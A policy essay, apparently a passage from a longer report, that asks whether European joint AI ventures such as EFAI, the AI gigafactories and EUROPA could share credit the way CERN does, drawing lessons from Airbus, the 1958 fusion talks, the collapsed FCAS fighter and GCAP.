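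CLAIRE, by then renamed CAIRNE, objected that the Commission's plans lacked essential features of CERN. CERN's convention supports the objection, because it sets up a single organisation with its own research programme and open results. A gigafactory, by contrast, rents out computing power to customers, who decide what to do with it and whether to publish.

The computers still matter. European researchers have found it hard to compete partly because they lacked enough chips, and CERN would have achieved little without its accelerators. The comparison is weak because the governments that pay for a gigafactory will get little credit for the models trained there. If a company trains an excellent model in one, people will associate the model with the company and its home country.

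### The Centre for Future Generations' design

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), another Brussels think tank, took the comparison more literally. In 2024 it estimated that a CERN for AI would cost €30 billion to €35 billion in its first three years, and in January 2025 it published a blueprint for the institution, which would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. The institution would do some of the research in its own laboratory and fund outside teams to do the rest. It would model that funding on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, whose programme managers have wide freedom to back risky ideas and drop those that fail.

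CFG also proposed several tiers of membership, so that trusted countries outside the EU could join on suitable terms. CERN, by contrast, gives its member states equal votes. Tiers would make it easier to admit new partners, but they would also make the members' ranking public, and a government in a lower tier would find it harder to present membership as a mark of status.

The think tank applied these ideas to a real plan in late 2025, after France, Germany and the Commission announced a "European Frontier AI Initiative". CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* welcomed the plan and listed five things its founders had to get right:

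- a precise mission
- a way of sharing computers, data and money
- security for sensitive research
- a leader with both scientific and political skill
- quick decisions

On the second, it recommended teams of mixed nationality, citing CERN, where people of more than 100 nationalities do research. Such teams would also make it hard to tell which country had done what, as CERN's author lists do.

CFG wanted the founders to move away from decision by consensus, citing the troubles of earlier European ventures. CERN's history only partly supports this advice, because majority voting does not help much if the outvoted members can leave. CERN's Council already takes most decisions by majority, yet the dispute over its second laboratory lasted for years because members could refuse to pay.

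The blueprint's security needs unavoidably conflict with the CERN model. CFG wanted the initiative to do sensitive research with both civil and military uses, and warned that spies would try to steal it. CERN's treaty rules out such secrets. Secrecy would give the members an advantage over outsiders but little prestige.

### Airbus as the model

Peter Altmaier, Germany's economy minister in the late 2010s, was among the politicians who called for an "Airbus for AI". He wanted a European industrial champion that could compete with American technology companies. The most developed version of the idea came in August 2025 from Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge. They proposed that middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with substantial resources, should build AI together through a joint enterprise. It would go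 well beyond research and make models and services for people to use.

Choosing Airbus over CERN changes what counts as success. A laboratory can succeed by discovering something nobody can sell, but an enterprise needs users, who will compare its product with ChatGPT or Claude and can easily switch. Airlines were slow to switch to Airbus, which took more than thirty years to deliver more airliners than Boeing and needed continued government loans in the meantime. A joint AI enterprise would need similar patience from its members, in a market where a model can be out of date within months.

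A state with a strong company of its own would also give up more under the Airbus model, because the joint firm would absorb that company. France today would have to merge Mistral into a firm in which France held only a partner's share. No French government has offered to do this. If one did, the history of EADS suggests that Germany would ask for equal ownership and smaller partners would ask for offices and senior posts. A government that doubted the product would sell might stay out, as Britain did in 1969.

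In Paris in December 2026, Airbus itself joined ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens in pledging to work together on industrial AI. According to Kitson (2026), in *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*, the companies had drawn up eight projects. Leaders at the Paris summit also supported a privately funded centre that would design chips for robots, cars, aircraft and weapons, with the first designs due by 2028. The companies expected their projects to add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's economy in the early 2030s, but had not settled how to pay for them.

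This is cooperation between industries on projects the companies chose themselves, but it is far from an Airbus. None of the eight companies gave up shares or merged a division. The Airbus consortium at least began with a product and government money.

### Four projects

In four other projects, public bodies have gone further than the eight companies. These projects differ considerably in what their members pay for and what they can claim.

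| | EUROPA | SPRIND competition | Gigafactories | European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Time on European supercomputers | €125m | €10bn public; €20bn sought from investors | More than €1bn to start, plus computing time |
| Who takes part | A consortium of European organisations | Competing teams | Groups of companies, with public backing | Seven states and the Commission, with private partners |
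| Leader | Domyn, an Italian company | Germany's innovation agency | A different group at each site | A director, whom the members' assembly appoints |
| Site | Existing supercomputers | Wherever the teams work | Seven planned | Legal seat in one of the member states |
| Openness | Open model | Teams keep their inventions | Customers decide | Open science |

EUROPA, a consortium led by Milan-based Domyn (formerly iGenius), won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge in June 2026. The Commission wanted an open model with at least 400 billion parameters that would work in all the EU's official languages. Of the four projects, EUROPA has the simplest route to pooled prestige, because it should produce a single model with a European name that anyone can try. But open multilingual models already exist, and the best are Chinese. If EUROPA's model is clearly worse, its openness will make that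 easy to see.

SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, runs a competition for teams with new approaches to frontier AI. It funds them in stages and drops some at each stage. Germany covers the whole cost and chooses the judges, so it can take credit whoever wins. The competition supports teams that might later work with joint projects, so it is not necessarily a hedge against those projects. But it gives Germany a separate national effort to point to if a joint laboratory disappoints.

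### Seven gigafactories

The gigafactories are by far the most expensive of the four. The European Commission expects them to create steady demand for advanced chips, which should encourage companies to design and eventually manufacture processors in Europe (*AI Gigafactories*). It opened its call for proposals on 30 July 2026 (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, as calling such computing power "a strategic necessity". The article also links the plan to fears that foreign suppliers could use Europe's dependence against it, so security explains much of the plan even without a wish for status.

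When the Commission invited expressions of interest in AI gigafactories in 2025, it received 76, covering 60 possible sites in 16 member states. This was far more than CERN had attracted for its second laboratory. In February 2025 the Commission planned to divide €20 billion between four gigafactories. By July 2026 it planned seven with a total of €30 billion, which reduced the average for each from €5 billion to about €4.3 billion.

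Having more sites allows more governments to open one. Spreading them out also makes technical sense, because a single region may not have enough spare electricity for several. The drawback is that a company training one very large model would rather have its chips close together. Even if all seven sites went to different countries, nine of the 16 states that showed interest would have none.

These sites are also less prestigious than CERN's. A laboratory brings famous scientists to a city, while a computing centre employs relatively few people once it is built, and most of its users are elsewhere. Companies may still settle nearby, and politicians can get some publicity from the opening.

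### The European Future AI Initiative

EFAI is the closest thing to a European CERN for AI. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched it in Paris on 2 December 2026. *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), a release from the French presidency, describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too slow to interest investors, too large for universities, and meant to go beyond large language models, the type of AI behind today's chatbots. The release justifies pooling by arguing that no European country or company could assemble the necessary people, money and computers alone. CERN's founders had used the same argument.

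EFAI appears to have grown out of the initiative that France, Germany and the Commission announced in 2025. The initials are the same, but "Frontier" has become "Future". The change makes sense if the laboratory does not intend to compete directly with the leading models, though Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* still describes the laboratory's subject as frontier models. The launch was originally planned for the first quarter of 2026. The laboratory should now start work in the second quarter of 2027, with five more governments taking part.

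Companies provide much of the money. The founding private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the starting budget of more than €1 billion may include that sum. The Élysée names two of them, Schwarz Digits (the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl) and the American chipmaker AMD. Depending on an American partner is a little awkward for a project about European sovereignty, but Europe has no manufacturer of comparable chips. AMD also has an interest in the project, since researchers who learn to use its chips may be less tied to those of its rival Nvidia.

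The states plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year on public computers for five years. GPUs are the chips most commonly used to train AI, and this amount is equivalent to about 11,400 of them running continuously. A single gigafactory would have nearly nine times as many.

All seven founders already have public supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland, Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany. Contributing computing time lets them take part without sending much money abroad, like the barter on the space station. As with that barter, the contributions are hard to value. An hour on one machine is not worth the same as an hour on another, so a member with older chips could supply many hours but little useful computing.

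### Small for a frontier laboratory

EFAI's budget looks small compared with a leading AI company's, though it is large by university standards. Spread evenly over five years, its €1 billion would provide €200 million a year, and its computing time would add another €200 million a year if each GPU hour is worth €2. OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing alone in 2024, according to the AI research group Epoch AI. That is roughly 16 times EFAI's yearly total, which also covers staff and offices, and OpenAI's spending has grown a great deal since then.

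The gap may widen. CFG cites Epoch AI estimates that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027, and says development costs are growing by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that rate, costs would rise twelvefold in two years, while EFAI's computing allowance would stay the same. EFAI's starting budget is also about a thirtieth of what CFG had thought a CERN for AI would need, over a longer period.

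Still, the computing pledge is not trivial. On chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed, 100 million hours would allow about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so EFAI could in principle train a model each year with seven times as much computation. That would leave no hours for the many experiments that precede a successful model, and the hours will be spread over several machines with different chips. But a laboratory looking for a new method needs only enough computing to show that the method works, so it does not have to match OpenAI's spending.

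EFAI is a different bet from CERN's first large accelerator, which was briefly the most powerful in the world. EFAI will never have the most computers, so its prestige will depend on better ideas. People will notice a discovery if it is important enough, but a government cannot schedule one the way it can schedule the completion of an accelerator.

The credit for EFAI's success could also go elsewhere. EFAI is meant to produce new European companies, each with its headquarters in one country. Because the laboratory will practise open science, American and Chinese companies will be able to use its published results too. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN in 1989, and CERN gave the technology away, but the companies that made the most money from it were mostly American.

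### Who claimed the lead

The seven governments presented EFAI as a joint initiative. The English release lists them alphabetically, with France second, so the order, like that of author lists at CERN, does not show who contributed most. The French version, the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), keeps the same order, although Germany (*Allemagne*) would come first alphabetically in French. The founders had probably agreed the list in English and did not want to reopen it.

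The setting was less neutral, since the launch took place at the Tech Creators Summit, which President Macron organised. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports that he closed the conference by saying that Europeans were "clearly convinced that we can win this race". The event was also part of a meeting between the French and Dutch governments, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, joined Macron in announcing the eight companies' pledge. France therefore got publicity without having to claim in writing that it led EFAI. Germany had been one of the two states behind the 2025 plan, but it is one of seven in the final list.

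In Poland, Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) announced in its headline that Poland was joining a great AI project, and noted that a Pole, Piotr Sankowski, sat on its advisory committee. Sankowski heads the institute IDEAS, which also belongs to ELAI. The headline presents Poland as joining someone else's project, although the official announcement describes it as a founder. Readers could take pride in a recognisable compatriot and in their country's admission to the group, as West Germans could when their country joined CERN.

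The Polish government had already sought a more prominent role two weeks before the Paris launch, when the prime minister, Donald Tusk, invited leading AI scientists and entrepreneurs to a summit in Warsaw planned for early 2027. He was responding to an appeal with 59 European signatories (Money.pl's *Tusk zaprasza czołowych inżynierów* (2026)). Poland may mainly want the investment and talent that such a meeting could attract, but it would have less need for its own summit if it were content with its share of the joint launch in Paris.

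### A seat and a director

The founders plan to make EFAI a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU created in 2022 for joint digital projects. An EDIC needs at least three member states and the approval of the Commission, which has promised to speed up the process. Its legal seat must be in one of the participating states, and its assembly of members must appoint a director. EFAI's members will therefore have to decide where to put the seat and whom to appoint as director, the two issues that caused the most trouble at CERN, ITER and Airbus.

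The computers are already in several countries, so the members could put offices beside them instead of placing the whole laboratory in the country that hosts its legal seat. This would please more governments, but it would make it harder to bring the best researchers together in one place, which is a large part of the case for a joint laboratory. ELAI already offers a network of separate institutes.

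As an EDIC, the group must also let EU member states other than its seven founders join on fair and reasonable terms. Spain, which has one of Europe's largest supercomputers but is not a founder, could therefore ask to join later. By Gilady's reasoning, easy entry would reduce the status that comes with membership. The founders would then have another reason to compete for the director's post and the site, which later members could not share.

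## Whether pooled prestige would carry over to strategic AI

Unlike EFAI, a shared frontier AI project would have to compete with the best existing models. Frontier AI is also a strategic technology, meaning that control of it affects military power or economic independence. The particles CERN studies have no military use, so its success is weak evidence that states would share something they might need in a war.

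Two failures are more informative. In 1958 European governments discussed joint nuclear fusion research but decided against a common laboratory. In June 2026 France and Germany gave up building a fighter aircraft together.

### Five reasons for doubt

Secrecy would make credit harder to share. On Barnhart's account, a secret feat earns no prestige, and CFG expects spies to target a European frontier laboratory. CERN can print the names of institutes in forty countries on a paper, but a laboratory that hides its methods cannot show who contributed what. However, people can judge a model without knowing how it works. Companies keep the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of their leading models secret, and the public still admires what the models do. Galileo similarly combines an open signal with an encrypted one. Members could therefore still gain prestige from models they release,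 but not from one they reserve for their armed forces.

Partners may also care about which of them gains more. In *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states turn down profitable bargains if a partner would profit more and could later use the advantage against them. He expressed a state's satisfaction as:

U = V − k(W − V)

Suppose a joint AI project is worth 10 to France and 14 to Germany. If k is how much France minds the gap, its satisfaction is 10 − 4k, so it will join if k is below 2.5. Military value tends to raise k, because a small lead could matter in a conflict. But Duncan Snidal argued in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that such worries shrink as the number of states grows, since a state that refuses to cooperate falls behind all those that do. France might therefore accept a slightly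 larger gain for Germany to keep both countries from falling further behind the United States.

CFG's call for quick decisions reflects another worry, that AI develops faster than states can conclude treaties. CERN's treaty entered into force more than four years after Rabi's speech in Florence. If the cost of developing a frontier model grows 3.5 times a year, as CFG's cited estimates suggest, it would grow about 150 times in four years, and a budget fixed in the treaty would be far too small. But CERN's provisional council chose Geneva and started designing the accelerator before the treaty entered into force. An AI project could also begin with a company's existing model, and members could set the budget each year. Rising costs also make it harder for a single state to continue alone, which strengthens the case for pooling.

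Private companies present a different problem, since they already build the most advanced AI models. No company wanted to build a giant accelerator in 1954, so CERN had no commercial rival for the credit. If governments license a company's model, users will probably credit the company and its home country. In the best counterexample, the Apollo programme, companies such as Boeing and Grumman built much of the equipment, but most people credit NASA and the United States with the Moon landing because the government set the goal and paid for it. However, those companies had no other customer for a Moon rocket, whereas a leading AI company has plenty of customers and can refuse a government's terms.

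Finally, the project might come third, behind American and Chinese models. Barnhart treats prestige as zero-sum, and if people see AI as a race, they may give a trailing joint model little credit. But status can also come from belonging to a small group. France became a nuclear power when it tested its first atomic bomb in 1960, after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. It didn't lose that status when other countries built better bombs, whereas users can easily abandon an AI model for a better one. Third place would still be an improvement for most European states, though it would appeal least to a state that thinks it could reach third place by itself.

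### Why CERN left out nuclear energy

CERN's founders avoided these problems by choosing a field with little strategic value. In 1950 nuclear physics included reactors as well as accelerators, and some French scientists wanted the joint laboratory to have both. But reactors produced plutonium for bombs, and governments hoped they would also produce cheap electricity. The founders settled on accelerators alone, which also allowed West Germany to join.

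Six governments later created a separate organisation, Euratom, for nuclear power. Britain, Switzerland and the Scandinavian members of CERN stayed outside it. CERN could therefore have a wider membership than Euratom, which dealt with the sensitive technology.

### The fusion plan of 1958

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atoms, as in the sun or a hydrogen bomb. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union had studied it in secret since the early 1950s. In 1958 they published much of their civil research for a United Nations conference in Geneva. *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025) uses British and CERN archives to explain why this openness did not lead to a joint laboratory.

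CERN was interested in fusion partly because its large accelerator was nearly finished, and its managers feared that engineers would leave once they had nothing left to build. Louis Armand, the president of Euratom, had a large budget and wanted to work with CERN. The president of CERN's Council, the French diplomat François de Rose, suggested plasma physics, the study of the hot gas in which fusion takes place. In May 1958 officials from both organisations planned a joint study group, which could recommend a European fusion centre.

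CERN's scientific advisers approved the study group despite doubts. Heisenberg, representing West Germany, warned that fusion would require an expensive new machine. Patrick Blackett of Britain thought it went beyond basic research and could lead to patent disputes. Cornelis Bakker, CERN's Director-General, had a press release ready, but on 20 June the members outside Euratom blocked the plan in the Council.

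A week later the Council adopted a British alternative, under which the group would survey existing research and make non-binding recommendations. The group would do no research of its own, and Euratom could only send observers. H. L. Verry, who advised the British delegation, admitted privately that others might see the delegation's efforts as a "sabotage of the French and Italians' interest" in working together.

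Britain led Western Europe in fusion. France and Italy knew they were behind and hoped to learn from their partners, but Britain would have given away more than it received. Britain also had a better prospective partner in the United States. On 3 July, six days after the Council's decision, the two countries signed an agreement restoring their nuclear defence cooperation. Hof argues that British officials did not want to endanger this privileged position by sharing too much with Europe.

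John Adams, who was still building CERN's accelerator, chaired the study group. It met three times between September 1958 and March 1959 and advised against a new joint laboratory. CERN's managers then recommended staying out of a field with commercial and strategic significance. By August 1959 Adams was also preparing to direct Culham, Britain's national fusion laboratory near Oxford. The study group carried on until 1964 as an informal network, which Adams called "more or less a private club with no offices, no officers and no funds".

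The failure had technical and financial causes as well as national rivalry. Scientists had learned at the Geneva conference that a working reactor was much further off than they had hoped. Nobody knew which kind of machine would work, so it made sense to try several small ones in different countries. Some physicists also feared that fusion would take money from CERN's accelerators. These were good arguments against building one big laboratory in 1959, but they do not explain why Britain tried to exclude Euratom from a study group.

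Britain refused to pool its fusion research for more than a decade, but in 1970 its atomic energy authority concluded that closer cooperation was becoming important because the research would soon need really large equipment. Britain joined Euratom in 1973. Despite its earlier refusal, it was chosen to host the Joint European Torus, a shared fusion machine that began work at Culham in 1983.

### How the Franco-German fighter failed

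Emmanuel Macron and Angela Merkel launched the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) in 2017, and Spain joined later. The plan combined a crewed fighter, drones and a "combat cloud", a secure network to connect them. According to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, Airbus and the French manufacturer Dassault shook hands on the project at the Berlin air show eight years before it collapsed.

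Dassault, which builds France's Rafale fighter, was to lead work on the aircraft, and Airbus represented both Germany and Spain. The three countries had agreed to share the work equally, so Airbus's German and Spanish branches had two-thirds of it and Dassault had only one-third. Dassault wanted enough authority to run the design, and Airbus did not want to become its subcontractor. Sprenger (2026), in *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*, attributes the failure to years of argument between the companies over leadership and intellectual property. These issues mattered beyond this aircraft because the company that controlled the design would be in the best position to build the next one.

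The governments also wanted different aircraft. France needed a fighter that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said Germany needed neither, and he publicly asked whether a crewed fighter made sense at all. A better division of the work would not have settled this disagreement. But governments can compromise on requirements or build two versions, so the dispute over control probably did more damage.

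Merz and Macron met in Montenegro on 5 June 2026 and concluded that they could not break the deadlock over the joint fighter jet (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). They had expected the whole programme to cost €100 billion. *Germany Kills €100 Billion FCAS Fighter at ILA Berlin* (Tech Times, 2026) reported that the programme had spent €4 billion over nine years without producing a prototype.

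France and Germany negotiated over appearances even as they ended the joint fighter project. A source told Rinke that the two sides might keep the name FCAS for the combat cloud and other remaining systems, so that Macron could give up the fighter without declaring the whole project dead. Partners can also compete to avoid blame for a failed project. German officials described a joint decision by both leaders, but by October *Successeur du Rafale* (Lausson, 2026), published in the French press, referred to Germany's withdrawal.

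### What France and Germany did next

France had a national alternative ready. On 10 June its armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, told the Senate that French industry could build the next fighter by 2040 (Boursorama, *Quel successeur au Rafale sans le Scaf?*, 2026). She said money already spent on FCAS would help. Three weeks later, Dassault's chief executive, Éric Trappier, told senators he regretted the end of the project (Public Sénat, *Avion de combat du futur*, 2026). In August he predicted that a new aircraft would be ready between 2033 and 2035. He offered other countries cooperation but ruled out joint development (Boursorama, *Super Rafale*, 2026).

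The French government then set its own timetable, with a prototype phase starting in 2027 and full development in 2029. It is also speeding up development of an improved Rafale that will fly with drones, according to *France Accelerates Rafale F5 Upgrade After Collapse Of FCAS Next-Gen Fighter Project* (Newdick, 2026). France may still look for partners, but it can start without them.

Germany had no such choice. Airbus and seven other companies formed an alliance called Team Gen 6 at the Berlin air show, and Airbus's defence chief said it had the expertise to build a new fighter (Space War's *German consortium hopes to build new fighter jet after FCAS collapse*). But industry sources told Hepher and Heine (2026) that the alliance was not an attempt to launch one (*Airbus-led alliance lobbies Germany on fighter jet project*). The companies also warned the government that a funding gap would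 destroy skills they could not recover.

In November defence minister Boris Pistorius said that German industry could not manage such a project alone (dpa-AFX's *Pistorius* (2026)). He said that Germany could join the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), a fighter that Britain, Italy and Japan are developing, or that Airbus could develop another aircraft with European partners for the early 2040s. British prime minister Andy Burnham had offered Germany a route into GCAP in October. Berlin agreed to explore it but called this "neither a decision nor a pre-decision", according to Großwald's *Burnham Offers Germany a Route Into GCAP With Italy and Japan* (2026).

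A paper from Pistorius's ministry reportedly preferred Sweden and Spain as partners (Linnemann (2026), in *Schweden oder Briten*). Volker Mayer-Lay, who follows the air force for Merz's party in parliament, also preferred them and would consider adding Canada (hartpunkt's *Kampfflugzeugentwicklung* (2026)). Germany would have more influence in a new project than in GCAP but would have to wait longer for an aircraft. Prior (2026), in *$87 Billion Defense Prize Hangs Over Germany's Next-Generation Fighter Jet Decision*, estimates that at least €80 billion depends on the choice, which the government plans to make by the end of March 2027. In the meantime Germany may buy more American F-35s, although Merz wants to show that Europe can develop such aircraft without relying on Washington.

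### Two fighters that survived

In the 1980s, France had already withdrawn from the joint fighter project that became the Eurofighter and developed the Rafale instead, as Meier (2026) recalls in *France and Germany abandon joint sixth-generation fighter project*. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain continued without France, and the Eurofighter entered service in 2003.

The four countries divided production according to how many aircraft each planned to buy:

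| State | Planned orders | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 232 | 37% |
| Germany | 180 | 29% |
| Italy | 121 | 20% |
| Spain | 87 | 14% |

This resembles ESA's geographical return, except that work is divided according to orders instead of contributions. Each country also has its own final assembly line. Four lines for one aircraft are expensive, but every government can watch finished fighters leave a factory at home. This avoids the kind of dispute over final assembly that Toulouse and Hamburg have had for decades over Airbus's airliners.

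GCAP is a closer parallel to shared frontier AI because its members gave up separate plans. In December 2022 Japan merged its national fighter project with Tempest, a British-led programme that Italy had already joined. BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company each own a third of the joint firm, Edgewing. The firm and the agency that supervises it both have their headquarters in Britain, but the agency's first chief executive was Japanese and the firm's was Italian, so each country had something visible to show for taking part.

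The equal shares also make it hard to admit another partner. Ulrich Schlie, a political scientist in Bonn whom Prior quotes, thinks GCAP would be Germany's best option but says it comes too late, because the partners have already made important decisions. Germany would have to accept a junior role, or the three founders would have to give up some of their work. The Italian side had criticised Germany's search for a partner by mid-November (Linnemann (2026), in *Kampfjet-Nachfolge*). Japan wants to replace its ageing jets by 2035 and has little patience for a delay.

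GCAP may have avoided a fight over leadership partly because Japan does not belong to the same status community, in Renshon's terms, as Britain and Italy. Few Japanese voters would see a British success as a Japanese defeat. CERN's founders preferred Switzerland to France as a host for a similar reason. But the Eurofighter's partners were all European, so partners need not come from different status communities. GCAP's success is also unproven, since it has not yet delivered an aircraft and FCAS also looked viable for several years.

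### How the doubts fare

The two failures support some of the five doubts better than others:

| Reason for doubt | Fusion, 1958 | FCAS, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Partial: Britain guarded work with military uses | Weak: the partners argued over who would own designs, not over hiding them |
| Comparing gains | Strong: Britain had more to give than to learn | Strong: each company feared strengthening the other |
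| Speed | Weak: fusion advanced slowly | Partial: nine years passed without a prototype |
| Private companies | Absent: fusion was government research | Strong: two firms blocked an agreement that both leaders wanted |
| Rank | Strong: Britain wanted to remain Europe's leader | Strong: Dassault would not give up the lead |

In both cases, it mattered that partners compared their gains and wanted to lead. These motives are hard to separate, because the leader of a project usually learns the most from it. Secrecy mattered less than one might expect. GCAP's members also share military secrets, which suggests that allies can do so if they agree on the other issues.

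In both cases, the state that obstructed the project thought it could do without it. Britain had its own fusion research and American help, while France had Dassault. The states with weaker alternatives were keener to cooperate but could not force anyone to share. The Eurofighter project followed the same pattern, losing the only member with a company that could build a fighter alone. If the pattern holds for frontier AI, a shared project would have the most trouble recruiting the states with the best programmes.

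The Dassault case also shows that a government may be unable to make its own companies cooperate. Macron had political reasons to save FCAS, but he could not easily order a private company to share its designs. An AI company would be even harder to direct if most of its customers and investors were abroad.

### Proposals for joint frontier AI

Some early proposals for shared frontier AI were more concerned with access than with prestige. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, 2023) described four possible bodies, including a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced models and help poorer societies use them. One of its models was Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poor countries. Barnhart and Snidal, whose arguments about prestige and relative gains appear above, co-wrote the paper.

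The Collaborative would offer its recipients little credit, because receiving a model is not an achievement. It is better suited to states that need the technology than to states that want recognition for building it. The authors worried that it could spread dangerous capabilities. Their closest equivalent to CERN was a separate AI Safety Project, which would give researchers large computers and access to advanced models. Safety research would be easier to publish than the design of a frontier model, so credit for it would be easier to share, but the project could not claim credit for building the models it studied.

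In the same year, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed a network of public, non-profit laboratories in several countries, in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*. He wanted several so that the failure or capture of one would not be disastrous. His reason was safety, but the network would also make prestige easier to divide, since each host country would have its own laboratory and director. But if five laboratories divided one budget equally, each would have a fifth of the computing power that a single laboratory could use, and perhaps none would reach the frontier.

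*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) goes much further. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people, and proposes that one secure international body be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its members would share the benefits. This would remove two of the five doubts, because no company could take the credit and the project could not come third without competitors. But each member would have to trust the others to stop developing such AI themselves, and the few top posts would become extremely valuable.

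MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) suggest a less equal arrangement in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, initially held a 61 per cent stake and managed the system. Members' votes were weighted by investment, and members received access to a worldwide network years before most of them could have built one. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that Intelsat is a better model for AGI than CERN because AGI would mostly have commercial uses.

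Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will share a valuable technology if it keeps control, but weaker evidence that its partners will be satisfied. American firms built most of the early satellites, and France and West Germany, both junior partners in Intelsat, responded by building their own, Symphonie. They needed an American rocket to launch it, and the United States agreed only if they did not use the satellite commercially. The dispute helped persuade European governments to pay for Ariane, a joint project they could lead themselves.

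The proposals offer members quite different bargains. The entries for credit are inferences from how each body would work.

| Proposal | Access | Credit | National programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Broad, especially for poorer states | Little for recipients | Continue |
| Bengio's network | Through several public laboratories | Some for each host | Continue |
| MAGIC | All members share the benefits | Shared, with no rival to take it | Stop at the frontier |
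| Intelsat model | Greater for larger investors | Mostly for the leading state | Depends on the terms |

None of these proposals specifies how posts would be distributed in nearly as much detail as France and Germany demanded in Airbus. That is reasonable for an early sketch, but governments would want those details before they joined. CFG's later blueprint, which has tiers of membership, is more specific about who could join and on what terms.

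### Adding to national programmes or replacing them

Countries give up much less by joining a project that adds to their national efforts than one that replaces them. In the earlier example of Grieco's formula, a joint project was worth 10 to France and 14 to Germany, so France would join if k was below 2.5. If France must also close a national programme worth 6, while Germany has none to close, France's net gain falls to 4 and the gap widens from 4 to 10. Its satisfaction becomes 4 − 10k, so it will join only if k is below 0.4. France would still gain by joining, but it would refuse if it cared half as much about the gap as about its own benefit.

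The members could narrow the gap by compensating France. Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in return for contracts and new facilities, and an AI project could offer a state the main laboratory, a larger vote or the first director. Each concession would make the project less attractive to the other members. Compensation would have to cover lost capability as well as prestige, and a state could not quickly rebuild a research team it had dismissed.

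GCAP shows that states will sometimes replace national plans with a joint one. Japan and Britain did so before either had built its new fighter, so each gave up only a plan. This opportunity arises every few decades, when air forces need a new generation of fighters. AI companies train new models every few months, so a state with a frontier programme would always be giving up something that already worked. Pooling is easier before a state has a frontier programme, and most European governments do not have one.

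An additive project would be much easier to start because it would not require the leading states to take part. It could give its members access, posts and some shared prestige, but if it succeeded, it would only add to the number of frontier developers.

Replacement could reduce that number only if the states with the leading programmes joined, but pooled prestige has least to offer them because they already have the technology and other countries recognise them for it. In 1958 Britain accepted meetings and the exchange of reports but not a common laboratory. The United States and China might accept something similar for AI, such as joint safety research, while keeping their frontier programmes.
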